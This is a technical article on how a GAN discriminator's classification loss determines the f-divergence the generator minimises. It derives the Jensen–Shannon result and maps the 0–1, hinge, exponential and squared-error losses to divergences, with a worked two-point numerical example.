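# The GAN Training Objective as Divergence Minimisation: How the Discriminator's Classification Loss Determines the f-Divergence

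## What are a GAN, a classification loss and an f-divergence?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning method for producing new samples that resemble a given set of data, such as photographs of faces or handwritten digits. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples. The discriminator takes a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the data rather than the generator.

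The discriminator is therefore a binary classifier, and it is trained with a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each possible output. When the discriminator is as good as it can be, its average loss equals, up to sign and constants, an f-divergence, which measures how far the generator's distribution is from the data distribution. Different losses give different f-divergences, so the choice of loss also affects the generator.

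### The two networks and their training

Let p be the probability density of the data and q the density of the generator's samples. The generator G takes a vector z of random noise and returns a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1. In the original game both networks act on one quantity,

V(D, G) = E_p[log D(x)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x))],

where E_p is an average over the data, E_q is an average over generated samples, and log is the natural logarithm. Training moves the discriminator's weights so as to raise V and the generator's weights so as to lower it.

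Training alternates between the two networks. The algorithm draws small, equal-sized batches of data and generated samples, then takes one gradient step on the discriminator's weights to increase V. After k such steps, it draws fresh noise and takes one gradient step on the generator's weights to decrease V. To compute the generator's gradient, the algorithm backpropagates through the discriminator, finding how a small change to each generated sample would alter D's output and, from that, how the generator's weights should change.

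Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, the setting that needs the least computation. They argued that training the discriminator to its optimum in every round would take too much computation and would lead to overfitting on a finite dataset. Alternating keeps the discriminator near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly enough. The theory mostly assumes the exact optimum, which training in practice only approximates.

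In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow defines a separate loss function for each network. The game above is the zero-sum case, in which the generator's loss is minus the discriminator's. He considers this case interesting mostly because it is easy to analyse.

### Why the generator cannot learn by likelihood directly

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probabilistic model, chooses the parameters that maximise the average of log q(x) over the data, where q is the model's density. This requires the value of q(x) at every data point, which a GAN's generator does not provide. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) distinguishes prescribed models, which have a formula for the density, from implicit models, such as a GAN's generator, which have only a procedure for drawing samples.

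In principle the procedure determines the density q(x), which one could find by adding up the probability of all the noise vectors that G sends close to x. If G is invertible and has as many inputs as outputs, q(x) can be computed as the density of the noise at the one z with G(z) = x, divided by the factor by which G stretches volume there. But for a deep network with fewer inputs than outputs, nobody can identify the right noise vectors or integrate over them.

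The generator's density q may not even exist in the ordinary sense. For digits of 28 by 28 pixels, *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) used a generator that takes 100 random numbers and returns 784 pixel values. Its outputs fill at most a 100-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. Such a surface has no volume, so the outputs have no ordinary density. Most derivations set this problem aside. For example, *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (Shannon, 2020) assumes that both densities exist and are positive everywhere.

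Even after training, the likelihood is hard to measure. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated it by fitting a smooth density to generated samples and evaluating the test data under that density, but noted that this estimate has fairly high variance and works poorly in high dimensions.

We can still compare real samples with generated ones, and a classifier is a natural tool for this. If it gives the correct probability that a sample at x is real, we can use Bayes' rule to convert that probability into the ratio of the data density to the generator density, u(x) = p(x)/q(x), without computing p or q separately.

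### Losses for a binary classifier

There are only two labels, real and generated, so two functions describe a loss completely. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call them the partial losses. Write l1(t) for the penalty on a real sample when the discriminator outputs t, and l0(t) for the penalty on a generated one. The log loss, also known as cross-entropy, has

l1(t) = −log t and l0(t) = −log(1 − t).

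An output of 0.9 thus costs 0.105 if the sample is real and 2.303 if it is not.

Suppose that a fraction π of the samples shown to the discriminator are real; in GAN training this is normally one half. The average risk of a discriminator D is

R(D) = π E_p[l1(D(x))] + (1 − π) E_q[l0(D(x))].

For the log loss with π = ½, R(D) is exactly −V/2, so raising V is equivalent to lowering the average log loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this amounts to maximum likelihood for the labels "real" and "generated". The likelihood of these labels is available even though the likelihood of the samples themselves is not. Losses other than the log loss can also be used, and *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs* (2025) reviews GANs built on arbitrary losses for class-probability estimation.

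The Bayes risk is the lowest average loss that any discriminator can reach for given p and q. It depends on the loss function and on how much p and q overlap. If p = q, a sample carries no information about its label, and with π = ½ the average log loss cannot fall below log 2, about 0.693. If p and q don't overlap, the Bayes risk for the log loss is zero.

A small example makes this concrete, and it will serve for the later calculations too. Let there be only two possible samples, A and B. The data have p = (0.8, 0.2), meaning that 80% of real samples are A, and the generator has q = (0.5, 0.5). A discriminator that outputs ½ for both points has an average log loss of 0.6931. Now take one that outputs 0.6 at A and 0.3 at B:

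- on real samples it pays 0.8 × 0.511 + 0.2 × 1.204 = 0.6495;
- on generated samples it pays 0.5 × 0.916 + 0.5 × 0.357 = 0.6365;
- the average of the two is 0.6430.

The Bayes risk is 0.6425, and only the discriminator that outputs the true class probability at each point achieves it. This is just slightly lower than the risk of blind guessing because the two distributions overlap a lot.

That the true class probability wins is a property of the loss, and not every loss has it. Take a single point x at which a fraction η of the samples are real. The expected loss of the output t is

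L(η, t) = η l1(t) + (1 − η) l0(t).

A loss is proper if t = η minimises this expression for every η, and strictly proper if t = η is always the only minimiser. For the log loss, the derivative with respect to t is (t − η)/(t(1 − t)), which is negative below η and positive above it, so the minimum is at η. With η = 0.6, the average loss is 0.673 for an output of 0.6, 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.984 for 0.9. The square loss, with partial losses (1 − t)² and t², is also strictly proper. The absolute error, with partial losses 1 − t and t, is not proper. At η = 0.6, its average is 0.48 for an output of 0.6 but only 0.40 for an output of 1, so training would push the discriminator towards 1 even though η is 0.6.

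Properness matters here because only a correct class probability converts into a correct density ratio. Once one treats ratio estimation as class-probability estimation, any proper loss gives a consistent objective, as *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) notes. (Statisticians usually say "proper scoring rule" for the same thing.)

The last layer of a discriminator produces a raw score v, which can be any real number, and a link function relates that score to a probability. The usual choice is the sigmoid, t = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which maps a score of 0 to ½ and a score of 0.405 to 0.6. In terms of the score, the log loss is log(1 + e^(−v)) on real samples and log(1 + e^v) on generated ones. Reid and Williamson call this combination of a loss and a link a composite loss. In their convention the link maps probabilities to scores, so the sigmoid is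 the inverse link.

Some losses are defined only in terms of the score and do not yield a probability through any invertible link. One is the hinge loss used in support vector machines, which is max(0, 1 − v) for a real sample and max(0, 1 + v) for a generated one. For every η strictly between ½ and 1 the best score is v = 1, so the score shows which class is more likely but not by how much. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan list the hinge among the proper scoring rules, treating v as the input to a sigmoid. The best output at η = 0.6 would then be 0.731 rather than 0.6, so the hinge is not a proper scoring rule. Reid and Williamson treat the hinge as an exception for this reason in their companion paper, *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009).

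### The family of f-divergences

An f-divergence compares two distributions by way of their density ratio. Ali and Silvey, Csiszár and Morimoto introduced the family independently in the early 1960s, according to Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*. Take a convex function f on the positive numbers, that is, one whose graph never rises above its chords, with f(1) = 0. Then

D_f(p, q) = ∫ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)) dx = E_q[f(u(x))].

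The f-divergence is the average, over the generator's distribution, of f applied to the density ratio at each point. On a finite set, the integral is a sum.

The best-known f-divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), with f(u) = u log u. It equals the average of log p(x) over the data minus the average of log q(x) over the data. The generator affects only the second term, so minimising KL(p ‖ q) is the same as maximising the likelihood. Minimising other f-divergences provides alternatives to maximum likelihood.

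When p = q, the ratio p/q is 1 everywhere, so the divergence is the average of f(1), which is zero. The divergence is never negative. Because f is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of f(p/q) over q is at least f evaluated at the average of p/q. That average is the total mass of p, which is 1, so D_f(p, q) ≥ f(1) = 0. If f is strictly convex at 1, the divergence is zero only when p = q (Sason and Verdú, 2015, *f-Divergence Inequalities*).

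Different functions can describe the same divergence. Add a linear term, g(u) = f(u) + a + bu, and the average over q changes by

∫ q (a + b p/q) dx = a ∫ q dx + b ∫ p dx = a + b,

a constant that does not depend on p or q. A term of the form c(u − 1) has a = −c and b = c, so it changes nothing at all. Sason also gives the converse: two functions that vanish at 1 produce the same divergence for all pairs of distributions only if they differ by such a term. This freedom is useful when a calculation ends in an unfamiliar f, since a known divergence may be hiding behind a linear term. It also explains why the constant in "up to constants" is harmless for training: shifting an objective by a fixed amount does not move its minimum.

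The value of an f-divergence generally depends on the order of the two distributions. In D_f(p, q), p is the data distribution, q is the generator's distribution, and f is applied to the ratio u = p/q. Swapping the distributions replaces f(u) with u f(1/u). For example, this turns u log u, the function for KL(p ‖ q), into −log u, the function for the reverse divergence KL(q ‖ p). Sason calls u f(1/u) the conjugate of f, which is different from the convex conjugate used to turn a divergence into a discriminator objective.

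The definition also needs a rule for points that only one distribution can produce. Where only the generator has mass, each unit of mass contributes f(0). Where only the data have mass, each unit contributes the limit of f(u)/u as u grows. This limit is infinite for KL(p ‖ q) and the Pearson chi-squared divergence, while f(0) is infinite for KL(q ‖ p). Four other common divergences stay finite even when the distributions do not overlap. In that case, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals log 2, total variation equals 1, and squared Hellinger and triangular discrimination both equal 2.

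### Seven divergences on two points

In the two-point example, the density ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 at A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 at B. Both points have weight ½ under q, so every f-divergence is the mean of f(1.6) and f(0.4). For KL(p ‖ q), f(1.6) = 1.6 × 0.470 = 0.752 and f(0.4) = 0.4 × (−0.916) = −0.367, with mean 0.193. Adding the linear term 1 − u to f changes the two values to 0.152 and 0.233, but their mean is still 0.193. The table gives the same calculation for each divergence in the list, with m = (p + q)/2. Logarithms are natural, so values that involve them are in nats.

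| Divergence | f(u) | Formula | f(1.6) | f(0.4) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p ‖ q) | u log u | ∫ p log(p/q) | 0.752 | −0.367 | 0.193 |
| Reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p) | −log u | ∫ q log(q/p) | −0.470 | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m) | 0.0349 | 0.0664 | 0.0507 |
| Total variation | ½ ∣u − 1∣ | ½ ∫ ∣p − q∣ | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
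| Squared Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | ∫ (√p − √q)² | 0.070 | 0.135 | 0.103 |
| Triangular discrimination (squared Le Cam) | (u − 1)²/(u + 1) | ∫ (p − q)²/(p + q) | 0.138 | 0.257 | 0.198 |
| Pearson chi-squared | (u − 1)² | ∫ (p − q)²/q | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

Computing such values from f is safer than copying formulas from the literature. The widely used table in Nowozin and colleagues pairs (u − 1)² with an integral that divides by p instead of q. On this example, the function gives 0.360 and the printed integral gives 0.5625. Their Jensen–Shannon function gives 0.101, twice the value of the integral printed beside it. Their row for the original GAN uses a function with f(1) = −2 log 2, although the caption gives f(1) = 0 for every function.

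Other differences are only conventions. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses the same functions as the table above for total variation, squared Hellinger and Pearson chi-squared. Sason and Verdú define total variation and Jensen–Shannon without the factor ½, which doubles both, and halve the squared Hellinger distance. Shannon rescales every divergence so that the second derivative f″(1) equals 1, which multiplies Jensen–Shannon by 4 and squared Hellinger by 2, and halves Pearson chi-squared.

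Shannon's scaling makes the numbers in the last column much easier to compare. They range from 0.05 to 0.36 before rescaling, but afterwards the six smooth divergences all fall between 0.180 and 0.223. Total variation is not among the six because its f has a kink at u = 1 and therefore no second derivative there. Near u = 1, a smooth f is approximately a linear term plus ½ f″(1)(u − 1)². The linear term averages out, which leaves the same quadratic for every smooth divergence, up to a scale factor. For distributions as close as these two, the choice of f therefore mostly sets the scale. The divergences differ by more than scale when the density ratio moves far from 1.

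## Why does the original GAN game end in the Jensen-Shannon divergence?

The value V(D, G) of the original game is −2 times the discriminator's average log loss on equal numbers of real and generated samples. If the discriminator reaches the lowest possible loss, V equals 2 JS(p, q) − log 4, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The generator can then lower V only by lowering that divergence. In the paper that introduced GANs, Goodfellow and colleagues proved this by finding the best discriminator for a fixed generator and substituting it into V.

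### The best discriminator for a fixed generator

Hold the generator fixed, so that q does not change, and write the two averages in V as one integral:

V(D, G) = ∫ [p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx.

The output D(x) affects the integrand only at x. If the discriminator can be any function with values between 0 and 1, its output at one point does not restrict its output anywhere else, so we can pick the best output at each point separately. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018) justify this step in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*. No discriminator can do better than the integral of the pointwise maxima, and the function that takes the best output at every point reaches that bound and is an allowed discriminator.

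At a single point, let a = p(x) and b = q(x), and let y be the output. We want to maximise

a log y + b log(1 − y).

The derivative is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero when y = a/(a + b). The second derivative, −a/y² − b/(1 − y)², is negative, so there is only one maximum. The optimal discriminator is therefore

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

D* is 1 where only the data distribution has mass and 0 where only the generator's distribution does. Where neither has mass, the discriminator's output does not affect V.

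With equal numbers of real and generated samples, D*(x) is the true probability that a sample at x is real, as expected from a proper loss. Dividing the numerator and denominator of D* by q(x) gives D* = u/(u + 1), so the density ratio is u = D*/(1 − D*). *Generative Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective* (Uehara, Sato and colleagues, 2016) therefore treats the discriminator's training as density-ratio estimation. If the last layer is a sigmoid, the raw score at the optimum is log u.

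In the running example, p = (0.8, 0.2) and q = (0.5, 0.5), so

- D*(A) = 0.8/1.3 = 0.615, and 0.615/0.385 gives back the ratio 1.6;
- D*(B) = 0.2/0.7 = 0.286, and 0.286/0.714 gives back 0.4.

Any other discriminator falls short by an amount that we can write down exactly:

V(D*, G) − V(D, G) = ∫ (p + q) [D* log(D*/D) + (1 − D*) log((1 − D*)/(1 − D))] dx.

The bracket is the KL divergence between two coin flips, the first with probability D* of heads and the second with probability D. It is zero only if D = D*, so the optimum is unique wherever p + q is positive. Biau and colleagues prove uniqueness with a different argument, for a generator density that is positive almost everywhere. The discriminator from the earlier example, with outputs 0.6 and 0.3, falls short of the maximum by only 0.001.

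### From the best discriminator to the divergence

Substituting D* into V gives

V(D*, G) = E_p[log(p/(p + q))] + E_q[log(q/(p + q))].

Now let m = (p + q)/2 be the equal mixture of the two distributions. Since p/(p + q) = ½ p/m, each logarithm splits into −log 2 and a comparison with m:

V(D*, G) = −2 log 2 + KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m) = 2 JS(p, q) − log 4.

For the running example, the average over the data is 0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 = −0.6390, and the average over the generator is 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714 = −0.6460. Their sum is −1.2850. Adding log 4 = 1.3863 and halving gives 0.0507, the Jensen–Shannon value in the earlier table.

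The same result fits the general form of an f-divergence. At a point with density ratio u, the best the discriminator can achieve, per unit of generator mass, is the maximum of u log y + log(1 − y) over y. That maximum is

u log u − (u + 1) log(u + 1),

which is a convex function of u. Its value at u = 1 is −2 log 2 instead of zero, which explains the odd GAN row in the table of Nowozin and colleagues. Adding the linear term (u + 1) log 2 turns it into twice the Jensen–Shannon function and raises the average by log 4. The logarithms in the loss are what produced this particular f. Welfert, Kurri and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses*, write V for a general loss as −E_p[l1(D)] − E_q[l0(D)], and other partial losses lead to other functions.

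The factor of 2 depends on how one scales V. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* multiplies each average by ½, which changes the maximum to JS(p, q) − log 2 but leaves the best generator the same.

### What the generator can achieve

JS is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal, so the minimum of max_D V(D, G) is −log 4, reached only when q = p. D* is then ½ everywhere. This result is the minimax theorem of Goodfellow and colleagues.

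The best classifier has an average log loss of log 2 − JS(p, q). A classifier that always guesses ½ has a loss of log 2, so the divergence is the difference between the two losses. The table varies the generator's share of A in the running example and keeps the data's share at 80%.

| Generator's share of A | D*(A) | D*(B) | Best average log loss | JS(p, q) | max V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.2703 | 0.4228 | −0.5407 |
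| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.6425 | 0.0507 | −1.2850 |
| 70% | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.6864 | 0.0067 | −1.3729 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.6931 | 0 | −1.3863 |

As the generator improves, the best classifier's loss rises towards that of a guess. (A rising discriminator loss in real training is weaker evidence, because the discriminator may just be badly trained.)

Whether some generator can reach q = p is a separate question. Sinn and Rawat (2017), in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training*, show that if the data fill a compact, connected and locally connected space, a continuous function of a single uniform random number can reproduce the data distribution exactly. Their construction uses space-filling curves, which are not differentiable, so it is little guide to what a network could learn by gradient descent.

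Biau and colleagues regard q = p as a very special case for real networks, since the data distribution is usually too complex to belong to the generator's family. With an unrestricted discriminator, the optimal generator is then the one in the family with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the data. They prove that exactly one such generator exists under fairly strong conditions. One condition is that the family contains every mixture of any two of its distributions, which we would not normally expect of a neural network's outputs.

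Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that q converges to p if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and small updates to q itself improve the objective. Their argument relies on convexity. For a fixed discriminator, V is a linear function of q plus a constant. The maximum of such functions is convex, so every local minimum of max_D V as a function of q is global. But training updates the generator's weights, and q depends on those in a complicated way. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* acknowledges that the convexity result does not apply there.

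*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out that the generator does not maximise the likelihood of the data, even though the discriminator is trained by maximum likelihood on the labels. The generator instead minimises a divergence that treats p and q symmetrically. Many implementations also give the generator a different loss from the one in V, but this does not change D*.

### What the derivation assumes

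Choosing the output at each point separately requires a discriminator that can represent D*, which unlimited capacity guarantees. A neural network uses the same weights at every point, so improving its output at one point may worsen it at another. If the network cannot represent D*, the highest V it can reach is below 2 JS(p, q) − log 4.

The derivation uses exact expectations over p and q, whereas training averages over samples. Sinn and Rawat derive the best unrestricted discriminator on a finite sample, which outputs at each observed point x the fraction of observations there that are real. This works well on the two-point example, because A and B each occur many times and the fractions approach 0.615 and 0.286. With continuous data, no value normally occurs twice, so the best discriminator outputs 1 on every real sample and 0 on every generated one, and its outputs elsewhere are arbitrary.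 V then reaches 0, the value it would have if JS were log 2, even if p and q are identical.

Unlimited discriminator capacity helps only when the expectations are exact. On a finite dataset, the discriminator needs some restriction to learn anything about the density ratio beyond the samples it has seen.

The formula for D* needs p and q to be densities with respect to the same underlying measure. Biau and colleagues allow this to be ordinary volume, a count of points or something more complicated. The equal mixture of the two distributions always works as the underlying measure, so the formula still holds when a generator's outputs fill only a thin surface. But the resulting divergence may not show how close the distributions are. For example, if the data lie uniformly on a line segment in the plane and the generator produces points uniformly on a parallel segment of the same length, the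 divergence is log 2 at any nonzero distance between the segments and drops to zero only when they coincide.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between the divergence and the geometry of low-dimensional models rather than a mathematical defect in Jensen–Shannon. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) argues that the situation is common, giving evidence that both real data and generated samples lie on low-dimensional surfaces, in which case a perfect discriminator exists. The identity V = 2 JS − log 4 still holds there, but V is constant, so it gives the generator no gradient to follow.

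### The information in one sample

In information theory, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a mutual information, which explains both its ceiling and its link to classification. If a fair coin Y decides whether a sample X comes from the data (heads) or the generator (tails), the divergence between the two distributions is the mutual information between X and Y. The unsigned note *Jensen-Shannon and the Mutual Information* describes this setup with two urns of coloured balls, where the discriminator has to guess the coin from the ball.

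Before seeing X, the uncertainty about the coin, measured by its entropy, is H(Y) = log 2. After seeing X, an average uncertainty of H(Y | X) remains. The mutual information is the reduction,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The remaining uncertainty is the log loss of a classifier that reports the true probability, which is log 2 − JS(p, q), so I(X; Y) = log 2 − (log 2 − JS(p, q)) = JS(p, q). The same result follows from the definition of mutual information as the average KL divergence from the distribution of X given the coin to the overall distribution of X, which is m. This is the equally weighted average of KL(p ‖ m) and KL(q ‖ m), which is how the Jensen–Shannon divergence is defined.

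In the running example, a sample is A with probability 0.65, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.6663 nats about the label, and B with probability 0.35, which leaves 0.5983 nats. The average is 0.6425 nats, so a sample provides on average 0.0507 nats, or about 0.073 bits, of the label's one bit of information. The divergence cannot exceed log 2 because a sample cannot provide more information about the label than the label contains.

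An imperfect discriminator has a higher loss than D*, so log 2 minus its loss is a lower bound on the divergence. For example, the outputs 0.6 and 0.3 give a bound of 0.0502, while the divergence is 0.0507. According to the note, the generator could therefore lower the estimate by loosening the bound, without bringing q closer to p.

### Unequal numbers of real and generated samples

Nothing forces the coin to be fair. Let π be the fraction of real samples, or equivalently the weight on the real half of the loss. The same pointwise calculation gives

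D_π(x) = πp(x) / (πp(x) + (1 − π)q(x)).

Recovering the density ratio now requires correcting for the proportions: u = [D_π/(1 − D_π)] × (1 − π)/π. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan include this factor in their derivation, but the shorter conversion they give later, D = u/(u + 1), holds only for π = ½. With four real samples for every generated one, the best outputs in the running example are 0.865 at A and 0.615 at B. The shorter conversion gives ratios of 6.4 and 1.6, each four times too large.

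Let m_π = πp + (1 − π)q. Substituting D_π into the average log loss gives a best value of H(π) − JS_π(p, q), where H(π) = −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π) is the entropy of the biased coin and

JS_π(p, q) = π KL(p ‖ m_π) + (1 − π) KL(q ‖ m_π).

This weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence is the information a sample carries about the biased coin. It is still an f-divergence, with f(u) = πu log u − (πu + 1 − π) log(πu + 1 − π), but is no longer symmetric in p and q. For π = 0.8, the example gives a coin entropy of 0.5004, a best loss of 0.4663 and a divergence of 0.0341.

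Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that changing π moves the objective between the two KL divergences. When π is close to 0, m_π is nearly q, and JS_π/π approaches KL(p ‖ q), the maximum-likelihood objective. When π is close to 1, JS_π/(1 − π) approaches KL(q ‖ p). In the running example, the rescaled divergence is 0.191 at π = 0.01, where KL(p ‖ q) is 0.193, and 0.220 at π = 0.99, where KL(q ‖ p) is 0.223.

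Huszár writes that real samples are over-represented when π is below ½, but his formula implies that they are under-represented. Approaching maximum likelihood requires showing the discriminator mostly generated samples.

He illustrated the effect by fitting a single round Gaussian to data that it could not match. At π = 0.1 the fit spread out to cover the data, as maximum likelihood would, while at π = 0.99 it concentrated on one region. He did not test how the change affects the convergence of GAN training. One drawback is that JS_π shrinks to zero as π approaches 0 or 1. At π = 0.01 it is only 0.0019 in the running example, so the generator has a much smaller difference to learn from unless one rescales its loss.

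## Which divergence does each classification loss produce?

The original GAN minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence because its discriminator uses the log loss. Every other loss leads to an f-divergence too. For a loss with partial losses l1 and l0, the function is

f(u) = −min_t [u l1(t) + l0(t)],

where t is the discriminator's output and u = p/q. Finding the divergence for a given loss therefore takes only a minimisation over a single number t. The hinge loss, for example, gives total variation, and the exponential loss gives the squared Hellinger distance.

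### Proof of the formula

Take equal numbers of real and generated samples and hold the generator fixed. The discriminator maximises V(D, G) = −E_p[l1(D)] − E_q[l0(D)], which is −2 times its average loss. Since p = uq, both averages can run over the generator's distribution:

V(D, G) = −E_q[u(x) l1(D(x)) + l0(D(x))].

As in the original game, the best unrestricted discriminator minimises the bracket separately at every x. The minimum at x is −f(u(x)), so max_D V = E_q[f(u)] and the Bayes risk is −½ E_q[f(u)].

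For this to be an f-divergence, f must be convex. For a fixed output t, the expression −u l1(t) − l0(t) is a straight line in u, and f is the maximum of all these lines. At a point λa + (1 − λ)b between two ratios a and b, the value of each line is the same weighted average of its values at a and b, which is at most λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b). Every line satisfies this bound, so their maximum does too, and f is convex.

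The argument does not depend on the shape of the loss as a function of t, so f is convex even when the loss is not, though a non-convex loss may be harder to minimise by gradient descent. Reid and Williamson's *Information, Divergence and Risk*, the journal version of their 2009 paper, makes the equivalent point that the Bayes risk is concave for any loss, proper or not.

The definition of an f-divergence also asks for f(1) = 0, which the formula rarely gives. Let B be the lowest average loss of a discriminator that ignores the sample and always returns the same output. Then f(1) = −2B. Subtracting this constant gives g(u) = f(u) − f(1), and

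max_D V = D_g(p, q) − 2B, and Bayes risk = B − ½ D_g(p, q).

The divergence is thus twice the amount by which the discriminator's loss falls when it observes the sample. According to Reid and Williamson, DeGroot introduced this reduction in 1962 and called it statistical information.

If both partial losses are non-negative, the Bayes risk cannot fall below zero, so the divergence is at most 2B. A non-negative loss with a finite B therefore never produces an unbounded divergence such as KL or Pearson chi-squared.

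### Where the result comes from

The formula is older than GANs. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009), in *On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences*, trace it to 1951 work by the statistician David Blackwell, which covered the 0–1 loss. Blackwell compared experiments, meaning different ways of observing a sample before deciding which of two classes it belongs to. One experiment allows an error rate at least as low as another's for every proportion of the two classes if and only if every f-divergence between its two class distributions is at least as large as under the other experiment.

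Nguyen and colleagues give a short proof. For each class proportion, the lowest error rate corresponds to a function of the form −min(u, c). Sums of these functions, plus a linear term, can approximate any convex function, so an ordering that holds for every function of this form holds for every f-divergence.

"On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences" goes beyond the 0–1 loss to address a practical problem in distributed detection. Sensors must compress their measurements before sending them to a central classifier, and the designer has to choose the compression and the classifier together. Training replaces the 0–1 loss with a smoother one, and the paper examines when this still leads to the right compression. Its Theorem 1(a) states that for any margin-based loss, the lowest risk is minus an f-divergence. A margin-based loss applies one function φ to the raw score v, so the loss is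 φ(v) on a real sample and φ(−v) on a generated one. The paper's formula has no factor of ½ because the two distributions include the class proportions.

Le, Nguyen and Phung (*KGAN*, 2017) derived the same result for GANs with equal numbers of real and generated samples. Balsubramani (*Linking Generative Adversarial Learning and Binary Classification*, 2018) restated it for arbitrary partial losses. He remarked that decision theorists had derived it repeatedly, but that GAN researchers seemed unaware of it. His version also covers a restricted discriminator, whose lowest risk is −½ E_q[f(u)] plus the excess over the Bayes risk. Kurri, Welfert and colleagues (*α-GAN*, 2022) proved the result for symmetric losses on probability outputs, and also proved a converse that starts from the divergence. Williamson and Cranko (*Information Processing Equalities and the Information–Risk Bridge*, 2024)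 extend the link between risk and divergence to more than two distributions.

### Five losses worked out

All five losses below are margin-based, so each needs only one function φ, and the quantity to minimise is uφ(v) + φ(−v).

**Log loss.** With φ(v) = log(1 + e^(−v)), the game is the original GAN game. The best score is therefore log u, f(u) = u log u − (u + 1) log(u + 1), B = log 2, and D_g is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Reid and Williamson pair the log loss with KL(p ‖ q) in their text, but their formula gives Jensen–Shannon when the two classes are equally common.

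**0–1 loss.** This loss charges 1 for a wrong label and nothing for a right one. If the discriminator labels x as real, it errs on the generated samples there, at a cost of 1 per unit of generator mass. If it labels x as generated, it errs on the real samples, at a cost of u. The cheaper choice costs min(u, 1), so

f(u) = −min(u, 1) and g(u) = max(0, 1 − u).

Adding ½(u − 1), which averages to zero, turns g into ½∣u − 1∣, the function for total variation. Since B = ½, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). In the running example, the best discriminator labels A as real and B as generated. It mislabels 20% of real samples and 50% of generated ones, an average of 35%, which matches ½(1 − 0.3).

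**Hinge loss.** Here φ(v) = max(0, 1 − v). For scores between −1 and 1, the cost is

u(1 − v) + (1 + v) = (u + 1) + (1 − u)v,

which is linear in v. The best score is therefore at an end of the interval: 1 if u > 1, at a cost of 2, and −1 if u < 1, at a cost of 2u. Moving beyond either end only raises the cost. If u = 1, every score in the interval is equally good. Thus f(u) = −2 min(u, 1), B = 1, and D_g is twice the total variation.

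Nguyen and colleagues also construct a non-convex loss with the same f, and so the same divergence, as the hinge loss: φ(v) = 2 − e^v for v ≤ 0 and φ(v) = e^(−v) for v > 0. For positive scores, the quantity being minimised is 2 + (u − 1)e^(−v), which falls towards 2 as v grows if u > 1. For negative scores, it is 2u + (1 − u)e^v, which falls towards 2u as v goes to minus infinity if u < 1. No finite score reaches either limit, so the minimum in the formula has to be read as an infimum.

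**Exponential loss.** This is the loss behind the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, with φ(v) = e^(−v). The derivative of u e^(−v) + e^v is zero when e^(2v) = u, so the best score is ½ log u and the lowest cost is 2√u. Hence

f(u) = −2√u, with B = 1 and g(u) = 2 − 2√u.

Adding u − 1 gives (√u − 1)², so D_g is the squared Hellinger distance.

**Squared error.** With φ(v) = (1 − v)², the target score is 1 for real samples and −1 for generated ones. Setting the derivative of u(1 − v)² + (1 + v)² to zero gives v = (u − 1)/(u + 1). At this score 1 − v = 2/(u + 1) and 1 + v = 2u/(u + 1), so the cost is

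(4u + 4u²)/(u + 1)² = 4u/(u + 1).

So f(u) = −4u/(u + 1) and B = 1. Adding u + 1, which averages to 2, gives (u − 1)²/(u + 1), the function that defines the triangular discrimination.

The table lists the results, where H² is the squared Hellinger distance and Δ is the triangular discrimination. The last three columns are for the running example, in which u is 1.6 at A and 0.4 at B.

| Loss | φ(v) | f(u) | Best score | max V | Best score at A, B | Divergence | Best average loss |
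|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | log(1 + e^(−v)) | u log u − (u + 1) log(u + 1) | log u | 2 JS − 2 log 2 | 0.470, −0.916 | JS = 0.0507 | 0.6425 |
| 0–1 | 1 if v ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | −min(u, 1) | any score with the sign of u − 1 | TV − 1 | positive, negative | TV = 0.300 | 0.3500 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − v) | −2 min(u, 1) | sign of u − 1 | 2 TV − 2 | 1, −1 | TV = 0.300 | 0.7000 |
| Exponential | e^(−v) | −2√u | ½ log u | H² − 2 | 0.235, −0.458 | H² = 0.103 | 0.9487 |
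| Squared error | (1 − v)² | −4u/(u + 1) | (u − 1)/(u + 1) | Δ − 2 | 0.231, −0.429 | Δ = 0.198 | 0.9011 |

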